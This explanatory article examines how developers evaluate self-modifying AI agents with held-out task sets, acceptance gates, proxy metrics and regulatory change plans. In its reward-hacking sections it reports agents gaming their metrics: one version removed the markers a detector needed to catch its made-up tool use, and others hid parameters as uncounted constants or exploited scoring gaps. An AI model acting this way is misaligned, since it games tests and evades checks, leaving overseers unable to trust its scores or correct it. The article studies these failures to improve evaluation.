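# Held-out tests for agents that modify themselves, and who sets the target

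## What a self-modifying agent is and why some tasks are kept from it

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it that lets it act. The program gives the model its instructions, connects it to tools such as a file editor or a command line, stores notes between tasks and controls the order of the steps. Engineers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. A self-modifying agent makes lasting changes to its own harness, or to the numerical weights of its model, based on how earlier tasks went.

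A self-modifying agent can save engineers the slow work of finding and fixing a harness's faults by hand. But it can also make itself worse, and a change that raises its score on familiar tasks may not help with the tasks users give it. Many developers therefore hide some tasks from the agent and score each changed version on them.

### What changes and what stays fixed

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent can store a skill in any of these parts. For example, it may save a useful routine as a new tool, as a written workflow in its prompt, as an entry in memory or, after training, in the weights.

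By one definition, an agent modifies itself when it makes a change to itself that outlasts the task. A coding agent that sees a test fail and tries again has adapted, but its plans and scratch notes vanish when the task ends. If it writes "run the tests before submitting" into its standing instructions, it has modified itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), however, also counts adjustments within a single task as self-evolution.

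Changing a model's weights takes more computation than editing its harness, and the effects spread through everything the model does. Harness edits are quicker and easier to undo, and most of the systems discussed here make only those, with the model frozen. Freezing the model also makes results easier to interpret. *Self-Harness* (2026), an experiment in which models revised their own harnesses, held the model, the evaluator and the benchmark procedure constant so that an improvement could be attributed to the harness.

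The evaluation machinery usually stays fixed as well. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) treats the program that marks a task as solved or unsolved as external and read-only. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) protect more of the system. The agent may not alter the evaluator, the access rules for the test data, the code that decides whether to accept a change, or the record of how much error the tests have already risked. Some designs leave more open to modification. In *Hyperagents* (2026), this includes the procedure that generates improvements, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that may revise permission rules and validators along with prompts and tool descriptions. Permission rules and validators restrain the agent, so an edit to them deserves more suspicion than a rewritten tool description.

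### One round of the loop

Suppose a coding agent can edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and its logs show that it fails on long files. The current version of the agent is called the incumbent. A proposer, often the agent itself, reads the logs and suggests a tool that replaces single lines. Adding that tool to the incumbent produces a candidate. The candidate attempts a set of tasks, and a grader scores its behaviour. An acceptance rule, called the gate, compares the candidate's score with the incumbent's. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent and the next proposal starts from there. Otherwise, the old incumbent stays.

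Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the same round in symbols in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. The incumbent at step k is A_k, the modification is c, and the candidate is A_k ⊕ c. If the candidate is accepted, A_{k+1} = A_k ⊕ c, and if it is rejected, A_{k+1} = A_k. The accepted agent also proposes modifications in the next round, so a mistaken acceptance can affect both the users' tasks and the quality of later proposals.

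Self-modifying systems divide the work differently. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) assigns execution, evaluation, optimisation and gatekeeping to four separate agents, and stores each accepted harness as a snapshot. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best-scoring version so far reads the archive of its predecessors and writes the next version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) finds that the prevailing gatekeeping rule is to keep any change that raises the score, and proposes a statistical test instead.

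The loop can run before anyone uses the agent or while people are using it. Before release, developers generate many versions, discard most and ship one. A bad candidate at this stage wastes computing time. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) makes a related distinction between self-evolution during training and at test time, when the agent keeps updating itself from its experience in deployment. *EvoTest* (2025) describes an agent that evolves at test time. After each attempt at a task, an "Evolver Agent" reads the full transcript and revises the prompt, memory, settings and tool routines for the next attempt.

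A bad change to an agent already in use can affect its users. Cai and colleagues describe MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of production agents and tests the rewrites on failures from actual use. It asks for the user's approval before installing a new version and can restore the old one if health checks fail. They point out that, despite these safeguards, the new version may fix the failures that prompted it but do worse on tasks that used to go well.

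### From proofs to benchmark scores

People wanted machines that could improve themselves long before language models existed, and judging the improvements was already difficult. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to replace that human judge with a theorem prover. His machine begins with a program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards:

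u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the machine's state, Env the state of the environment, r the reward at each step and T the end of the machine's life. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching on and finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore covers those alternatives too, and Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the available resources.

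The drawback of requiring proof is that the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness results show that any sufficiently rich consistent formal system contains true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time and memory will fail to prove many more. For agents built on language models, the more mundane obstacle is that no one has axioms from which to derive whether a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an extra testing tool, which seems obviously helpful to a coding agent but may confuse it, depending on the model's training and the other tools. The researchers dropped the proof requirement and instead tested the modified agent on coding benchmarks.

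Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has a command line and a basic file editor. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model reads logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and suggests one new feature. The parent then adds that feature to its own code, which produces a child. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outscore its parent.

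Scores come in when the system chooses parents. An agent with benchmark score α and n working children receives the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, against about 0.05 for a childless agent at 20%. After ten working children the stronger agent's weight has fallen to about 0.05 as well, so the search turns to less explored branches.

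Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real issues from software repositories, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attempt the SWE-bench tasks and o3-mini to attempt the Polyglot ones. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

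The archive seems to have mattered. When the researchers removed it and always built on the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. When they kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as parent, it reached 39.7%. The best agent's ancestors include two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A gate requiring improvement at every step would have discarded both. This supports keeping weaker versions while searching in a sandbox, but it gives no reason to install them for users. A developer can keep them in the search and still apply a strict gate to whatever goes into service.

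### Why the agent must not see every task

Giving up the proof means relying on a measurement, and it helps to have a symbol for what the measurement is meant to find. Cai and colleagues use J. Let r(t, o), a number between 0 and 1, be the reward for output o on task t. Then

J(A) = E[ r(t, o) ]

where the average runs over the tasks users actually bring and over the randomness in the agent's outputs. J(A) is the agent's true expected performance. A candidate deserves adoption if J(A_k ⊕ c) > J(A_k). Nobody can observe J directly, since that would take every task users might ever bring. Developers observe the average reward on n sample tasks, which is an estimate of J, here written Ĵ.

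The estimate is rough when there are few tasks. Three successive versions of the agent built by Robeyns and colleagues scored 44%, 27% and 53% on the same 50 SWE-bench questions. At that sample size, the standard error of a single score is about seven percentage points, so some of the variation may be luck, which is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Bias is a more serious problem, and it arises when the proposer has seen the tasks.

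Take a shop whose agent answers emails about returns. The shop has 100 past emails with known correct answers and splits them three ways:

- The *development set* has 50 emails. The proposer may read them, along with the agent's failures and the right answers.
- The *gate set* has 30. The proposer never sees their content or answers, and scores on them decide whether the shop accepts a candidate.
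- The *audit set* has 20. The proposer does not see these either, and their scores decide nothing. The shop uses them only to measure how good the agent has become.

The held-out tasks are the gate and audit sets together. Suppose the incumbent answers 30 of the 50 development emails correctly, or 60%. The proposer reads the failures and writes the correct replies to ten of them into the agent's memory. On the next run the agent answers 40 of 50 correctly, which raises Ĵ on the development set to 80%. J has not changed, because future customers will send different emails. On the gate set, the incumbent and the candidate both get 18 of 30 right, so the gate rejects the change. A proposer can also overfit more subtly, for instance by adding an instruction that suits shoe returns because most of the 50 emails happen to concern shoes.

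Why have an audit set as well? The gate set loses some of its independence each time it picks a winner. With 30 emails and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is about nine points. Suppose the proposer submits ten candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and their results vary independently. The best of the ten will score about 74% on average, and a shop that keeps the top scorer and quotes its gate score will report a gain of 14 points that does not exist. On the audit emails the same agent should average 60% again. Twenty emails would be a thin audit in practice, with a standard error of eleven points. ZayxShawn's experiments use 40 tasks for the decision and a separate 120 for the audit. (Papers do not agree on names: ZayxShawn calls the 40 deciding tasks the "dev" set, though they do the work of a gate set.)

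The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such division. The same tasks supplied both the failure logs and the scores that steered the search, and in the SWE-bench runs the diagnosing model could read the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of hard-coded answers. Even so, the Polyglot results show the expected gap. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.0% and 14.2% on the same two sets, so the 50 tasks were not easier in general, only for the agent that the search had selected on them. With 50 tasks, a seven-point gap could be partly chance. But the full benchmark includes the search tasks, so if the agent did about as well on those as before, it scored below 30.7% on the tasks that were new to it.

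Moving agents between the two benchmarks is a better audit. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2% and close to what the Polyglot run itself achieved, which is good evidence of a general improvement. The gain was much smaller in the other direction, where the agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% at the start. Swapping the underlying model also gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% where the starting agent scored 19.0%, but on Polyglot the same swap left a lead of about one point, 36.8% against 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues take these results to show that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot figures support this only weakly. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from tasks used in the search, so it is best read as a search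 score.

### Target, proxy and reward hacking

Held-out tasks address the difference between Ĵ and J, but not whether r rewards the right thing. The target is what the people responsible want the agent to achieve, which they may never have written down. The proxy is the measurable score that stands in for the target.

Robeyns and colleagues had to choose a proxy for a good coding agent. They gave benchmark accuracy half the weight and low cost and speed a quarter each, with cost counted up to $10 per problem. Under those weights, saving $2 per problem raises the score as much as solving ten more problems in every hundred. Some users would accept that trade and others would refuse it, but the formula applies the same weights for everyone, and a larger set of test problems would not reveal the disagreement.

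Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its score on the proxy without achieving the target. A coding agent might write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, and a support agent scored on how many conversations it closes might close them without answering. Sometimes the agent interferes with the measurement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, reports that one version of the agent removed the markers a detector needed to catch its made-up tool use. Keeping tasks secret helps against an agent that memorises answers, but it gives little protection when the same trick works on every task, because the held-out score then rises along with the development score.

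## Who decides what the agent should achieve

Suppose two versions of a customer-support agent each handle 2,000 tickets. Version A closes 90% of them, but customers reopen 30% of the closed tickets because their problem is still there. Version B closes 75%, and customers reopen 5% of those.

| | Version A | Version B |
|--|--|--|
| Tickets closed | 1,800 (90%) | 1,500 (75%) |
| Closed, then reopened | 540 | 75 |
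| Closed for good | 1,260 (63%) | 1,425 (71%) |

Version A would win by 15 points if the gate counted all closed tickets, but version B would win by eight if it counted only tickets closed for good. Testing on more held-out tickets wouldn't resolve this, because someone still has to choose the metric, and that choice determines which version customers get.

A compromise still involves a choice. Suppose the score is the share of tickets closed minus w times the share reopened. A then scores 0.90 − 0.27w and B scores 0.75 − 0.0375w, so they tie at w ≈ 0.65. A wins if w is 0.5, and B wins if w is 0.8. Both values sound reasonable, and a team could settle on either without noticing that it had chosen between A and B.

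"Closed for good" is a proxy too. Some customers give up without reopening their ticket and are counted as satisfied. B leads by 165 tickets, so if 165 more customers had given up on B than on A, the two versions would have satisfied the same number of customers.

### Who sets the target and what they cannot see

Several parties can shape the target of an agent like this, and each of them sees only some of what matters.

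| Who | What they can set | What they cannot easily see |
|--|--|--|
| Developer | The metric, the grader, default limits on the agent's actions | The circumstances and house rules of each company that uses the agent |
| Deploying company | The business goal, weights on cost and speed, the threshold for accepting a change, forbidden actions | How the underlying model works, and which customers gave up in silence |
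| User | The task at hand, and a verdict on the result | Effects on other users, and what the service costs |
| Domain expert | Criteria for a correct answer, and model answers | Cases nobody has shown them, and how often each kind occurs |
| Regulator | Forbidden outcomes, and the evidence a maker must supply | Most of what happens between one filing and the next |
| The agent | Sub-goals and, in some systems, metrics and test cases | Any wish that nobody wrote down |

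One organisation can hold several of these roles. When different organisations hold them, each may know little about what the others do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 widely used agents, gives the example of HubSpot Breeze, which companies use to build agents for their own business tasks. HubSpot's software selects the underlying model. The customer fills in prompt templates, chooses what triggers the agent and decides which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. If agents like these began to modify themselves, an acceptance test built from tasks common to all customers could pass a change that helps a retailer but harms an insurer.

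How a requirement is written matters, as well as who sets it. If it is only a weight in the score, a candidate can make up for violating it by doing better elsewhere. Suppose a closed ticket earns one point and revealing a customer's address to a stranger loses 20. A candidate that reveals one address but closes 30 more tickets than its rival still scores 10 points higher. A company that would never accept that trade needs a separate rule that rejects any candidate seen to reveal an address, however many tickets it closes. That rule can only catch disclosures that occur during the test.

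### What gets lost between a wish and a score

Suppose the head of support wants customers to get their problem solved without writing twice. A gate can't apply that wish directly, so her team first turns it into an instruction: "Resolve routine requests and pass the rest to staff." The instruction doesn't define "routine" or specify how long a customer may wait for a member of staff, so two employees could read it differently and both be following it.

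The team then breaks the instruction into criteria that a grader can check, such as whether the reply arrived within an hour, stated the right refund and was polite. A reply can meet all three and still not solve the problem. The criteria also cover the failures the team thought of, which are mostly ones it has seen.

Finally, someone collects past tickets and marks the agent's reply to each as a pass or a fail. This leaves out requests that never came up in the period the tickets cover. It also gives a barely adequate reply the same mark as an excellent one, so a change that only improves adequate replies to excellent ones doesn't raise the agent's score at the gate.

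Turning a criterion into code can also change its meaning. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study in which participants wrote checks for a model that extracted names of people and companies from tweets. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers. One meant that the model should not extract Nike at all if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike". Another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the "#" character. It matched what the second participant wanted but not what the first wanted, and more grading could not have fixed this because every available check had the same fault.

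### People change their criteria while grading

Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for the tweet task while thinking aloud, with 100 outputs to look at. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and generated several possible checks for each criterion, some in code and some as prompts for a second model. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with their marks.

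Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One of them also mentioned twice having marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

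Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but they discover those criteria by grading. At the end, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks agreed with their own marks. The median rating was 4, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 6.

A study of nine people is too small to show how common criteria drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it stops with practice, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. That seems plausible, but one short session couldn't test it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) later found some evidence that fits when they interviewed 20 teams with agents in use for *Measuring Agents in Production*. In different industries, teams start with a small set of questions and approved answers, collect real interactions, and expand the set as experts review them. The interviews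 did not measure whether the experts changed their minds about old cases, so they are better evidence that criteria grow than that they shift.

People are still worth involving despite this unsteadiness. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria chosen by a person, with a fully automatic predecessor. On product descriptions, the person's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic tool's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, both approaches caught 33% of the bad outputs, but the person needed three checks instead of five. Many of the automatic tool's extra checks tested things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone.

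Criteria drift is a problem for self-modifying agents because a candidate may behave in ways the incumbent never did, and criteria that people worked out from the incumbent's outputs may not cover the new behaviour. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. A team with a self-modifying agent could take those 20 from several versions of the agent, then read a sample from each candidate that passes. Revising the criteria later is harder because scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

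### When raising the proxy cannot harm the target

Even with settled criteria, pushing up the proxy may push down the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is impossible. They work with policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns on the target and J₂(π) what it earns on the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

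J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is unhackable if no switch of policy that raises the proxy can lower the target. Of versions A and B of the support agent, the one that scores higher on closed tickets scores lower on tickets closed for good, so closed tickets are a hackable proxy for tickets closed for good.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a less clean house above a cleaner one, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can leave rooms out as long as their combined value never exceeds the value of a room it keeps. A proxy that ignores differences in value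 can also be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen.

The robot has only eight policies. For certain larger sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This rules out a proxy that is simplified but still useful. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open region, which means roughly that somewhere in it one can adjust all the action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

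The reason is geometric. A policy's average total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less, and the sum runs over all states and actions. J is therefore linear in the visit counts F. If two linear functions rank policies differently, they slope in different directions, and from any point inside the region some small step goes up on one and down on the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best doesn't help, because that set contains an open region as well.

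Skalse and colleagues show that when the list of policies is finite, every target has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but does not rank the policies exactly as the target does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A list of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line, shows why this is needed. If the target ranks one policy above the other, a proxy can rank them in only three ways. The same order makes it equivalent to the target, the reverse order makes it hackable, and a tie makes it trivial.

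A gate that compares one candidate with one incumbent is in that position, and its proxy ranks the two correctly, ranks them incorrectly or fails to rank them. Over a whole run, the gate compares a finite number of versions, so a safe proxy exists if the theorem's other assumptions hold. But to recognise it, the developer would have to know how the target ranks those versions, and would then not need a proxy. The proposer also keeps adding new versions after the developer has chosen the metric.

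The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would find it, so many hackable proxies may serve well in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the target under some reference policy, and it counts one as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the target than the reference policy. For a self-modifying agent, the incumbent is a natural reference. Replacing B with A because A closes more tickets would then be clearly harmful. Keeping A when B is available would not be, because nobody is worse off than before, although the company has missed a better agent.

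### Dividing the work between people and the agent

Since the developer can't prove the metric safe, it matters who may change it. The blog techntrek (2026) describes how Autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2026 project, divides the work by file. A person writes the agent's instructions in a plain-text file. The agent edits a second file, which contains a small language model and its training code. A third file prepares the data. The agent may not edit that file, install new software packages or change the evaluation.

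Karpathy also fixed the metric. It measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, and lower is better. Counting per byte keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary, since a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer pieces. The five-minute limit on each training run is also part of the target, because a design that learns slowly will lose even if it would win after a day of training. The agent modifies another model rather than itself, but designers of self-modifying agents usually protect the evaluation in the same way.

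Separate files don't help when the metric itself has a gap. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that one person built and applied to open problems in mathematics, quantum information, chip design and astronomy. Its protected part holds the scoring programs, the hidden data, the budget and the gate. The agent may propose edits to its prompts, tools and skills, and to the procedure that suggests improvements.

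One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, scored by its number of parameters. One run produced a working design with five parameters. In the next session, the agent reported a network with one parameter after two and a half minutes. It had moved the other four into the surrounding program as constants, where the scoring program didn't count them. Ganesan changed the rule so that constants serving as parameters count as parameters, and the count went back to five. In a search for planets, which show up as regular dips in a star's brightness, an agent noticed that the score didn't limit credit for dips seen only once or twice. It submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs.

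Ganesan reports four such incidents, in a system whose agents had no access to the scoring programs' protected copies or to the hidden data. In two of them, agents described the trick in their notes or messages before Ganesan spotted it in the scores. Reading an agent's notes is therefore an easy way to find gaps in a metric, but it works only if the agent writes them down.

The people in this project did much more than set goals. For most tasks Ganesan chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and the starting solution, and updated the notes between sessions. Ganesan also wrote the search strategies, short instructions such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". An algorithm assigns one to each attempt and favours those that have worked. On one mathematical problem the original strategies produced nothing, and two of the six attempts didn't search at all. Ganesan replaced the strategies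 by hand, and the next session lowered the best known bound from 12 to 10. It isn't clear how much the new strategies contributed, because the successful direction had also been suggested in the notes and there was no comparison run. The search did not invent the new strategies, and Ganesan counts them as the operator's work.

Thresholds are also part of the target. The only change to the agent itself that reached the gate was a set of four lessons from earlier runs. The agent scored 0.944 on the development tasks with the lessons and 0.927 without them, a small gain that could have been noise because it came from a single run. It scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks either way. The lessons also made the agent cost 2.02 times as much to run. Ganesan had set the limit at 1.5 times, so the gate rejected the change. A limit above 2.02 times would have let it through.

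### When agents write the metric

In three further runs, Ganesan supplied only a goal in plain text. An agent chose a problem and wrote a scoring program and test cases for it, and a second agent tried to trick the program. In one run, the system looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would not have reported it.

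None of the checks caught the error. The second agent had prepared 23 invalid solutions, and the scoring program correctly rejected them all. But the tests covered only whether it accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, not whether it gave better networks better scores. The search found no improvement, so the mistake did no harm this time. Ganesan had made the same error by hand on a chip-design task, and suggests scoring a few solutions of known quality and checking that they rank in the right order.

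Another approach is to let agents write many metrics and combine them. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried this on the design of programs that solve large logic puzzles. A person set the overall goal, and over the course of the search the agents wrote 42 scoring functions. The system ranks all designs under each function and gives function i the weight

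w_i = max(τ_i, 0) × 0.9^(age of i)

where τ_i is its median rank correlation with the other functions. Functions that disagree with most of the others lose their influence, and older functions gradually lose theirs. One of the agents can also adjust the weights.

As its inventors point out, this method can go wrong when most of the functions share a mistake, because those functions agree with each other and gain weight. To compare methods, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra used an outside measure they had chosen themselves, the largest puzzle size at which a program solves more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. All runs started from a program that reached 453 variables. Two runs with a single fixed metric, which served as the expert starting point, reached 2,560 and 640. The evolving combination reached 1,280 in the same comparison and 1,810 in an earlier campaign. Without the agent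 that adjusts the weights, it reached 905.

The same fixed metric produced the best of these results and one of the worst, so a single run is weak grounds for crediting or blaming whoever wrote the metric. There were also too few runs to tell whether a fixed or an evolving metric works better.

### Who judges the agents in use

Most of these experiments have a program that can check the answer, but agents in companies often don't. In addition to the interviews, Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question on evaluation methods, and they could name more than one. Of these, 74% rely on people to check outputs, 52% use a language model as judge and 42% use fixed rules. The people who check may be domain experts, staff who operate the agent or its end users.

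With 31 responses, the 74% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The sample also leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the figures are rough at best. All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge also had people review its work, which is understandable given the errors such judges make. Some sent experts the answers that the judge scored with low confidence, along with a random sample of those it scored with high confidence.

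Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, on monitoring the agent in use, or on giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Pan and colleagues heard several reasons. In regulated fields, building a test set can take months of expert work. When each client has its own tools and rules, one test set doesn't fit them all. Feedback can also come late. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient has to wait.

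These teams would struggle to run the gates that researchers test on coding benchmarks, and few are trying to. Only 9% of the survey's respondents used software to optimise their prompts automatically, and one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored it. If such a team let its agent modify itself, it would need to write down judgements that its experts now make case by case.

Outsiders can see even less of how companies set and test their targets. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for all 30 agents in their index and asked the developers for corrections, but only four developers sent substantive comments. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it. The companies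 may run tests they don't publish.

### Rules that fix the changes and tests in advance

In some industries, the maker has to show a regulator how it will judge changes. For example, manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI may need to adjust the software repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the application for the device. Without such a plan, they might have to apply for approval before each change (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025).

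According to the Federal Register (2024) notice announcing the FDA's final guidance, the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their likely impact. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again, provided it follows the plan and documents what it does, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The current edition of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025, and its recommendations are not binding.

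The maker of a program that flags possible fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of held-out images, with no more than a stated number of false alarms. The FDA would then review this gate once instead of reviewing every candidate, so a gap in the gate could let through many bad changes.

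The procedure suits an agent whose proposer may make only a few kinds of change, such as retraining on certain data or moving a threshold within a range, because the maker must describe specific changes in the plan. If an agent may rewrite any part of its own code, nobody can list its edits beforehand.

The EU AI Act contains a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a provider that substantially modifies such a system must put it through a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The article doesn't specify whether an agent that edits its own prompts or tools "continues to learn", so it would be risky for a provider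 to rely on the exemption without legal advice.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn, such as a hiring agent that learns from its own past rejections. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs to the system's later operation, and must have measures to deal with any loops that remain.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

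## Choosing the tasks to hold out

Once a company has decided what its agent should achieve, it needs tasks to measure that on, and the obvious source is real use. Suppose the head of support draws closed tickets at random from the past three months. As long as customers keep asking for much the same things, the agent's average score on those tickets estimates J, its expected performance on the tasks users bring. An average score on tasks written for the test doesn't estimate J in this way, because the writer decides how often each kind of request appears.

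Real cases are hard to reuse. An email about a refund makes sense only alongside the order, stock and refund policy as they stood that day, so someone has to rebuild those for the test. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, point out that a failure in production often leaves a single record of what the agent did, with no way to reproduce the failure or check a fix. Past cases also leave out requests customers haven't made yet. Tasks written for the test help with both problems, but it is safer to report their scores separately from those on the random sample.

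### Rare cases that cost a lot

Random sampling works badly for rare requests where mistakes do serious damage. If one ticket in 500 comes from a customer whose account someone has stolen, a random sample of 200 tickets has a 67% chance (0.998^200) of containing none. The company would need about 1,500 tickets to be 95% sure of including at least one.

Whoever builds the test can search past records for 50 tickets about stolen accounts and deliberately add them to the held-out set. These tickets need their own minimum score because they are too rare to have much effect on the overall average. Suppose the agent handles 80% of ordinary tickets correctly but only 40% of stolen-account tickets. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, its average is 79.9%, so even a change that ruined its handling of stolen accounts would barely lower the average. Even an agent that gets all 50 right could still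 fail on up to about 6% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

### How many tasks a gate needs

If an agent succeeds on a share p of all tasks and the held-out set has n tasks drawn independently, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At p = 0.7, that gives ±14 points for 40 tasks and ±3 points for 1,000. A gate compares two scores, and if each version attempts its own sample, the errors of both add to the uncertainty.

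| Tasks per version | Interval for one score | Interval for the difference between two |
|--|--|--|
| 40 | ±14.2 points | ±20.1 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 | ±9.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |
| 8,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 |

A test with 40 tasks can't show a two-point gain, because each task is worth 2.5 points. With 1,000 tasks, a two-point gain is about one standard error of the difference between the two versions' scores, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 8,000 tasks for each version.

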